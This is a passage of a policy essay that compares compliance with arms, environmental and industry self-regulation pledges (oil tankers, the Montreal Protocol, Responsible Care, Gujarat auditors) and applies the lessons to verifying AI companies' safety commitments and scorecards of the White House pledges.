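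Most companies' safety promises resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the INF Treaty, since outsiders have no general right to inspect. In the 1980s, the convention's members agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, and the Soviet Union used its reports to repeat its claim that its work was defensive. Self-reporting can expose an honest mistake, but exposing deliberate deception also requires someone with independent knowledge. That person was a laboratory director in the Soviet case and would most likely be an employee at an AI company, particularly for models the company uses internally and has never released.

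## Comparisons within environmental treaties

No two arms treaties had the same members, weapons and stakes, so it is hard to tell which feature of a treaty affected compliance. Oil tankers allow a cleaner comparison because, from the late 1970s, the same states applied two sets of rules to the same ships for the same purpose. Compliance was higher with the expensive rules, which nearly all owners obeyed, than with the cheap ones, which many crews ignored.

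### Oil tankers

After a tanker delivers its crude oil, about 0.4 percent of the cargo sticks to the tank walls. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. By the 1970s this put about a million tons of oil into the sea each year. A 1994 study by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), examines how states tried to stop these discharges.

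One set of rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, it could leave no visible trace of oil. Further out, it could discharge at most 60 litres per mile, and no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity over the whole voyage. A ship that carried 150,000 tons could therefore discharge 10 tons, whereas a careless crew would discharge about 600. Crews could cut their discharges without new equipment by letting the oil and water separate in one tank, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the oil.

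The other set of rules required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing uses some of the cargo to clean the cargo tanks. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that segregated tanks cost $5 million per ship plus $1,500 per voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner, while careful handling of the waste oil could save $17,000 per voyage. Several shipping powers had opposed the equipment rules, although states had adopted the discharge limits unanimously.

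Oil tankers complied better with the equipment requirements than with the discharge limits, contrary to what one would expect. At the end of 1991, 94 percent of large tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98 percent of newer ones. In oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, the companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit that took effect in 1978, and independent tankers about thirty times. The surveys then stopped, so the evidence for later years is weaker. Studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the fleet was breaking the limit in 1981 and 15 to 20 percent in 1989. These assumptions suggest that compliance improved, but even the 1989 figure is well above the share of large tankers that lacked the required equipment in 1991.

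Motive explains more of this than lack of means does, because separating oil from water was simple. Independent carriers were paid for the oil they loaded, not the oil they delivered, so wasted oil cost them nothing. Oil companies, which owned their cargo, cut their discharges when oil prices rose in 1973, years before the limit took effect.

But owners installed segregated tanks even though they had even less to gain from them. Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to who could detect a violation, who could act on it and what the violator stood to lose.

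Violations of the limit on oil discharges were hard to detect because there were few witnesses in the open ocean. The law required captains to log their discharges, so it relied on them to incriminate themselves. Aircraft could spot a slick, but often nobody could tell which ship had left it. Inspectors at the loading port could catch a tanker that arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, but those ports belonged to oil-exporting states, which cared little about pollution and would have lost business to neighbours that did not inspect. Violations of the rule requiring tankers to have segregated tanks are much harder to hide, because the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that certifies ships) all know about the ship's equipment before it sails. There are also fewer chances to break the equipment rule: one per tanker, compared with 300 chances to exceed the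 discharge limit for a tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years.

Coastal states had reason to punish discharges on the high seas but had to refer them to the flag state, where the ship was registered. Flag states earn registration fees and would lose ships to more lenient states if they were strict. The equipment rules let any state inspect a tanker in its own port and detain it. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. All fourteen checked tankers' pollution certificates, although several had voted against segregated tanks.

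Fines for illegal discharges were small and rare. From 1983 to 1990, port and coastal states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected, and fewer than 15 percent of the cases referred to flag states ended in a fine. The average fine never exceeded $7,000. But a tanker without the right equipment could not get the certificate it needed to buy insurance and trade internationally. Detention cost several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions.

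States rarely had to detain anyone. If fear of detention had been the main reason for compliance, some owners would presumably have tested which states would actually detain them, but Mitchell found no early wave of violations. He thinks most owners concluded that they could not get a shipyard, a certifier and an insurer to all go along with a breach. This form of enforcement works by withholding in advance something the offender needs. It also solved the trust problem in an assurance game, because each owner could see that competitors were paying the same cost.

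Cost savings and American pressure also explain part of the compliance. Crude oil washing saved about $9,000 a voyage, so owners had a financial reason to adopt it. When they had a choice, they fitted it to 89 percent of their older tankers and segregated tanks to only 36 percent. Segregated tanks are therefore better evidence of the treaty's effect. American pressure helped to get the equipment rules adopted, but the United States bought less than a fifth of the world's oil imports, and owners could have satisfied American demands by refitting only the ships that served American ports. Mitchell concedes that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth.

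Discharge at sea remains hard to police. According to Environmental Health News' *Oil slicks from ships rarely reported despite satellite evidence of widespread pollution*, researchers found 90,411 slicks from ships in satellite images from 2014 to 2019, but authorities had received reports of only 474 of them. SkyTruth's *Oil pollution in European waters* (2022) notes that European authorities confirmed just 32 slicks as oil in 2019. Most slicks now come from the oily water that collects in a ship's bilges, not from tanker cargo, so they do not show that tankers have resumed discharging cargo oil.

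Ships must carry equipment that cleans oily water, but crews can bypass it. On the tanker *Swift Winchester* in 2022, crew members did so by running a hose between two tanks, and a low-ranking engine crewman reported them. The ship's manager pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $2 million (Schuler (2025), in *V.Ships Norway Fined $2 Million for Illegal Oil Discharges from Tanker*). This shows a limit of equipment rules, since cleaning equipment protects the sea only when the crew uses it, unlike segregated tanks, which are part of the ship's structure.

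### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its members had strong reasons to comply, because substitutes arrived sooner and cost less than many had feared. They also used both help and threats to encourage compliance.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries about ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money to cover the added cost of switching to safer chemicals. The money comes from a fund that richer members pay into. Every member reports its production and trade each year. A government that expects to miss a deadline can report itself to a committee of ten members, which works out a recovery plan with it. These arrangements closely match what Chayes and Chayes recommend.

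Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, and they agreed to stop importing products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore meant losing markets, which removed much of the advantage of leaving other countries to cut CFCs. Members can also suspend the treaty rights of a government that breaks the rules.

The first serious test came in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they would miss the phase-out date of 1 January 1996. Their economies had shrunk after communism collapsed, and as industrialised countries they could not draw on the fund. The committee treated the announcement as a report of non-compliance. Members supported aid from the Global Environment Facility instead, on condition that the governments supplied data and kept to a timetable. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals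 to certain former Soviet states. The other members adopted the decision despite Russia's objection.

Lack of money was a real obstacle in Russia, where CFC production ended in 2000 after foreign donors paid to close the factories. But smugglers had been selling CFCs profitably in Western countries that had stopped making them, so a subsidy alone would have left a motive to keep producing them. As in the European Union, one cannot separate the effects of help and pressure.

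The second test involved a breach that no government reported. The concentration of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, should have fallen faster and faster in the air as old foam released the last of it. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, while governments reported almost no production.

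The researchers had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

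The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then went to China and found foam makers using CFC-11 illegally on a wide scale. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the location using measurements from South Korea and Japan and weather models that simulated how plumes travel. Emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year (*How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, by members of the team in Dialogue Earth). That was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, or possibly more (Environmental Investigation Agency, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). Where the rest came from is unclear, partly because the monitoring network leaves much of the world uncovered (The Conversation,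 2019).

Chinese authorities closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before 2013. Exposure apparently worked within a year or so, as the managerial view would predict, and the treaty's own penalties played no visible part. But it worked by influencing the Chinese government, which could shut down the factories that had been breaking the rules because CFC-11 was cheap. The episode also gives a value of about five years for the detection delay L in the simple model, since emissions rose after 2012 and scientists published the discrepancy in 2018.

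Other emissions are harder to judge. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still released 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting solvent whose dispersive uses members had phased out by 2010. The treaty still allows factories to use it as a raw material, so its presence in the air does not by itself prove a breach. Emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that an amendment to the treaty requires members to destroy as far as practicable, fell in eastern China from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023. They remain higher than governments' commitments imply, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. Both studies covered areas where instruments can detect emissions well, and a country with no station downwind would attract less suspicion.

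### Who notices a breach

Neither the ozone treaty's committee nor its reporting system discovered the CFC-11 emissions. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) offers a general account of who detects breaches, based on what governments want and what victims can see. A victim can detect a breach easily if both its effect and its source are obvious. For example, an exporter knows when a foreign government has blocked its goods. By contrast, nobody can feel the ozone layer thinning, and a fisherman with empty nets cannot tell whose boats took the fish.

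Governments, for their part, invest in monitoring only if they want to protect the victims. The two conditions together give four arrangements:

| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot easily detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims tell their governments, which complain (trade) | A central body inspects (nuclear materials, IMF loans) |
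| **Governments do not, or only partly** | Victims and campaign groups publicise it (human rights) | Campaign groups investigate (many environmental treaties) |

A central monitor is therefore most needed where the victims of a violation cannot detect it themselves, but governments fund a good one only where they also want violations found. Under environmental treaties they usually do not. A government would like its neighbours to pollute less, but it does not want inspectors in its own factories. Dai cites an American audit of seven environmental treaties, in which only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report for 1990. The ozone committee could do little more than consider what governments sent it.

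Campaign groups fill some of the gap in monitoring. Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan, and wildlife groups have tracked whaling ships. But these groups choose their own targets and may care more about publicity than a complete record. Dai warns against simply copying nuclear inspections into environmental treaties, because governments that don't want the information won't support the inspections.

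The CFC-11 case fits this account only in part. A campaign group found the factories, but scientists at an American government agency, who had been measuring the gas for decades, gave the first warning. Governments may fund monitoring as scientific research even if they would refuse to fund it as a way to police compliance.

### Kyoto and Paris

Breaches of climate treaties are fairly easy to detect but harder to punish. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Crossen explains that members wanted a credible way to enforce these limits because they were binding. They created a compliance committee with one branch to help countries comply and another to enforce the limits. A country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 would have to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, and would lose the right to sell emission permits.

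The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch was effective in minor cases. In 2008 it suspended Greece from permit trading because its emissions accounts were inadequate, and Greece fixed them within months. Canada was a harder case because it had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would withdraw, and the environment minister said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

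The penalty was also weaker than it looked. A country that exceeded its target by 100 million tonnes would have had 130 million tonnes deducted from a future target, but it still had to negotiate and accept that target. Canada's withdrawal resembles a company rewriting a safety promise just before the promise becomes expensive, though a state has to give a year's notice.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol had complied, nine of them with the help of permits or credits from elsewhere. Much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry before anyone had signed the protocol, and the United States never joined. As with Article VIII, the signers' compliance is little evidence of what the commitment changed.

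Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own climate target. It must submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. A committee can help governments that fall behind but cannot punish them. This lack of penalties helped the agreement attract nearly every country.

Most Paris Agreement targets fall due in 2030, so a final count is not yet possible, but the early record is mixed. Only 13 of 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline. China had promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and reached it in 2024. India had promised that half its generating capacity would not burn fossil fuel by 2030 and reached that in 2025. By then, solar panels had become so cheap that these promises may have required little that the two countries would not have done anyway. The United States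 had promised to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. It cut them by about a fifth, faced no penalty, and in January 2026 left the agreement for the second time.

Governments as a group are behind on their climate targets. The UN Environment Programme projected in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every government met its target, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in place. The gap between these projections measures expected non-compliance. Penalties might not have closed it, because the Kyoto Protocol had penalties and its most expensive promises still failed.

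### Which AI promises can an outsider inspect?

In the case Mitchell studied, negotiators improved compliance by regulating how ships' tanks were built instead of how much oil captains discharged at sea, because breaking the construction rules required the cooperation of several outsiders. The comparison raises the question of which AI safety commitments a state or company could break alone, and which it could break only with the help of others.

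It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework, but a framework is not a physical barrier like segregated tanks, which keep oil out of the ballast by their construction. Physical security at a data centre is closer to the tanks, because an inspector could examine it and a company would find it awkward to remove. Classifiers that screen a public model's answers are more like the bilge filter, because outsiders can test them but the company can switch them off for particular users or for its own staff.

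Promises about conduct inside the company, such as how hard testers try to draw out a dangerous ability or whether employees use an unreleased model without safeguards, most resemble rules on discharges from ships. These decisions recur many times, leave little trace outside the building, and may be visible only to an insider like the engine crewman on the *Swift Winchester*. A breach would harm the public, who could not see it coming, and governments that want a strong AI industry have mixed feelings about monitoring it. On Dai's account, monitoring under these conditions falls to campaign groups and independent researchers. They can sample the air for pollution, but they have no similar way to detect a breach from outside a data centre.

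It is also unclear who would act as the insurer and the classification society. Chip suppliers, cloud providers and large customers all have something a developer needs, but they earn money by supplying it, and some developers own their data centres. A company's promise to give a named outside tester permanent access might be easier to check than a promise to test its models thoroughly. It would replace hundreds of private decisions with one visible arrangement, although the company could still cancel that arrangement unless someone else had the power to delay a model's release.

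## Measured results of earlier company pledges

Companies pledged to cut pollution long before any pledged to test AI models, and their record is unusually easy to check. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so researchers can compare companies that pledged with those that did not. In most comparisons, the companies that pledged did no better than the others, and in some they did worse.

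### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans, according to polls, did not tell one chemical company from another. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that every member had to adopt.

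Members had more than 100 practices to follow, but they set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", expelled nobody for falling short.

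King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's total with what its size and line of business would predict. Members emitted more than predicted when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. However, that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect.

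The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have shifted their attention to non-members. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but mostly at companies that had not joined, and a comparison with non-members would not show that benefit.

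Selection effects can make treaties look more effective than they are, but they may make Responsible Care look less effective than it is. Companies with serious pollution problems may join such a programme to learn from others or to repair their reputations, and their slow progress may then reflect the size of those problems.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used pressure on a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership in a self-regulation program from the company's reasons for joining. For example, if a company owns plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, strict local rules in New Jersey make the company more likely to join but do not directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if cleaner techniques spread from one plant to the other.

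Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent in a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. The plants cut their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions. The size of this effect depends on the method. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

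A pledge could make pollution worse by relieving pressure on companies. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, since a member that has an accident can point out that it followed accepted practice.

### Fewer accidents

The same programme did much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, about 15 percent of the same starting rate. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods found a reduction,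 and even the smaller estimate implies that members avoided losses of $180 million a year.

This part of the pledge probably worked because companies themselves lose money from accidents. An explosion wrecks the owner's equipment, stops production and brings lawsuits, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A manager who attended one of the association's many workshops and learned a better way to prevent explosions had good reason to use it. Sharing know-how, a managerial remedy, suits promises that companies already want to keep. Accidents are also harder to hide than slow progress in reducing waste.

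### Outside certification

From 2005 the association required its members to get certified by outside auditors and to complete their audits by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. It found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

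The auditors may have checked the wrong thing. According to a 2013 draft of the study by Vidovic and colleagues, certification showed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. A company could pass without cutting its emissions. Certification also came late, when a voluntary scheme could add less because laws and regulations already covered much of the same ground. They covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

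The association modelled its certification scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In two careful studies, plants certified under that standard cut their emissions more than other plants did. But those plants chose to seek certification, while the association required it of every Responsible Care member.

### Early and late joiners

Utilities joined the US Climate Challenge programme at different times, so researchers can compare signers with each other as well as with companies that stayed out. Power companies and the US Department of Energy set it up in 1994, when the Clinton administration was considering limits on greenhouse gases. The industry wanted to show that it could cut emissions without a law, and the department advertised that a successful voluntary effort might make regulation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target for 2000 and could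 leave at any time without penalty.

Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two joined the program at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to negotiate its terms; 21 joined later, and 49 never did. Because utilities chose whether and when to join, the researchers first estimated how likely each was to join early, late or not at all, and then related those probabilities to its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners did significantly better than non-members, but late joiners and members as a group did not.

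The estimated benefit of joining early is too large to believe. Joining early would have cut an average utility's emissions from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 tons in 2000, a 70 percent reduction. Delmas and Montes Sancho report decreases of 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all members, apparently by spreading the totals over five years. Their regression also models the level of emissions without controlling for each utility's level before the programme, so some of the gap may predate the pledge. The existence of a difference between early and late joiners is more believable than its estimated size.

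Early joiners were more visible, had closer ties to the trade association and faced more political pressure in their home states. They had also already spent more on controlling air pollution and hoped to get credit for it if the government later introduced tradable emission permits. Late joiners had spent less than even the companies that never joined, but they could benefit from being listed as members. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group named Virginia Power as one of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

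A pledge without entry requirements can thus attract both companies that have already done what it asks and companies that want to hide that they haven't. Early joiners may tolerate the latter because a pledge with many signatories is better protection against regulation. A company's signature is therefore poor evidence of its conduct, unlike a government's acceptance of Article VIII.

### Regulators in the background

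Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 to study American industrial facilities that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

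The finding about threats is consistent with the worry that coercion drives out goodwill, but it could also be a selection effect, since regulators presumably threaten the facilities they trust least. The companies that most needed reform were the least likely to reform themselves, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

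American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects its members' plants and presses them to fix the problems it finds. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator could spend money on safety without losing customers to rivals that did not. Members also faced the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

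Rees had no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute. But his explanation matches King's later, more general account of self-regulation in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, have an impartial party check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules.

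### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The carmakers wanted to avoid a law, and the Commission agreed not to seek one as long as they kept to the agreement. One of the carmakers' conditions was that foreign competitors make an equivalent effort, much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies.

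The promise was clear because it consisted of a number and a date, and officials published the average every year. Its weakness was that it applied to the association as a whole and set no target for individual carmakers, so a company that sold heavy cars could leave the reductions to others.

The average for new cars in the European Union fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to 163 in 2004, partly because carmakers sold more diesels, and the association met an interim goal for 2003. The decline then slowed to about a gram a year as buyers chose bigger and more powerful cars. Fiat, which sold mostly small cars, was already close to 140 grams by 2005, so the technology existed. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law. In 2008, when the promise was due, the average was about 154 grams.

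The European Union adopted the law in 2009. It gave each manufacturer a limit adjusted for the weight of its cars, so that the whole fleet would average 130 grams by 2015. The fine for exceeding the limit rose to €95 per gram for every car sold. The fleet reached 127 grams in 2013, two years early. Emissions fell by a little over 2 grams a year between 1995 and 2006, and by almost 5 grams a year between 2006 and 2013.

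Emissions fell faster partly because of fines, but also because fuel prices, a recession and new national taxes on high-emission cars pushed buyers towards smaller models. Some of the decline appeared only in the laboratory tests used for the official figures. The gap between those tests and emissions on the road widened from around 10 percent in 2001 to around 40 percent in 2015. Carmakers chose and paid the testing services that certified their figures, so those services had little reason to look for tricks.

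### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires the auditor. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor and could hire a different one the next time. The penalties were severe, as the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, but plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

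In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
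| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers remeasured 20 percent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules to check the auditors' reports. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant complying with the law.

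The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' measurements. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from better auditors.

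About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower than at the other plants by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings are spread. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

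The experiment tested the changes only as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could have kept the higher fee without doing better work, and without random assignment, they would still have competed for clients by being lenient. The higher fee also addressed a lack of means, because auditors cannot afford to measure pollution for less than the measurements cost. The results therefore support the enforcement view, but the managerial view may also explain part of the effect. In 2015 the regulator issued a revised audit scheme with random assignment, set fees and rechecks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

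### From factories to AI companies

These studies would be hard to repeat for AI because there are so few AI companies and they publish no annual figure comparable to pounds of toxic releases. King and Lenox point out that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules.

The accident results depended on having enough accidents to count, about four a year for every 100 plants. The worst AI disasters may happen once or never, so a company's clean record would be weak evidence that its precautions are good. The likely reason for the result may still apply, since AI companies are probably more willing to keep promises that protect themselves, such as guarding their model weights against theft, than promises that mainly protect outsiders. But a company may spend too little on preventing theft, because it would not bear all the harm from stolen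 weights.

If AI companies behave like American utilities, the seven that first signed the White House commitments should have done more to carry them out than later signers. But this difference would be weak evidence that the pledge itself worked, because the first signers included most of the largest and most visible developers.

AI companies also have less regulation behind their promises than polluters had. Responsible Care failed to reduce emissions even though government inspectors visited many of the same plants, which is a discouraging precedent for pledges without inspectors. Frontier developers are few, like the nuclear operators, so they could monitor one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. But nuclear operators hardly competed with each other, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

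The finding about who hires the auditor should carry over best, because AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors. Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year and a standard way to measure soot, so a second measurement could expose a false one. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and two honest testers may disagree about whether it is dangerous. A common fund could still pay the testers, which would stop a company from withholding the fee after an unwelcome report, even if nobody could prove which tester was right.

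## Scorecards of AI companies' promises

Few outsiders can enter an AI company and check what it reports, as engineers did at the polluting plants in Gujarat. Researchers and campaign groups have instead scored the companies using mostly the companies' own published documents.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect disloyal staff, and limits access to people who need it. Two researchers separately judged each of the 16 signers on the documents it had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 otherwise.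 They ignored leaks and press reports.

The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because about half of the final scores were 1s, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time.

The average company scored about 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off and the others had had at least 15 months. Averages varied widely between commitments:

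| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. (One of the paper's tables credits Palantir with all three security indicators, although the text gives it none. That one change would lift the average to 23 percent.)

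The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 43 percent. American utilities showed a similar gap between early and late joiners. But six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and none of the later signers did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent. The gap therefore probably has more to do with which companies lead the industry than with when they signed. Some of the gap also comes from the scoring, because forum membership could earn a company a point for sharing information about risks.

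### Silent compliance and empty credit

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing proof. If 12 of the 16 companies protected their model weights well but only three of them published proof, scorers would credit three companies, or 19 percent. The score would be the same if only three companies protected their weights and all three published proof. This ambiguity matters most for security, where companies have reason to stay quiet. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

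The scorers were also inconsistent when a promise didn't apply to a company. The nine signers that had no audio or image models to watermark all received full marks for watermarking. If all those points were automatic, they make up 7.5 of the 52 percentage points in the overall average. But the scorers gave no similar credit to signers that largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

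Another possible reason for Meta's zero on security is that, at the time, it published the weights of its main models for anyone to download. In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also marked Meta down on weight security and linked this to the debate over open release. The White House commitment covers unreleased weights, so it applied to Meta's weights, but only until it released them.

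It is harder to remove credit for things a company would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. The automated part of the search covered each company's actions since the start of 2023, so it could turn up actions from half a year before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did.

Companies have judged themselves more generously than the researchers have. Meta says it met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, which the researchers had already counted as public reporting. Salesforce cites its bounties for reported flaws but does not say that they cover its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists what it has done on each commitment, so readers can at least see which claims to dispute.

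### The Seoul pledge and safety frameworks

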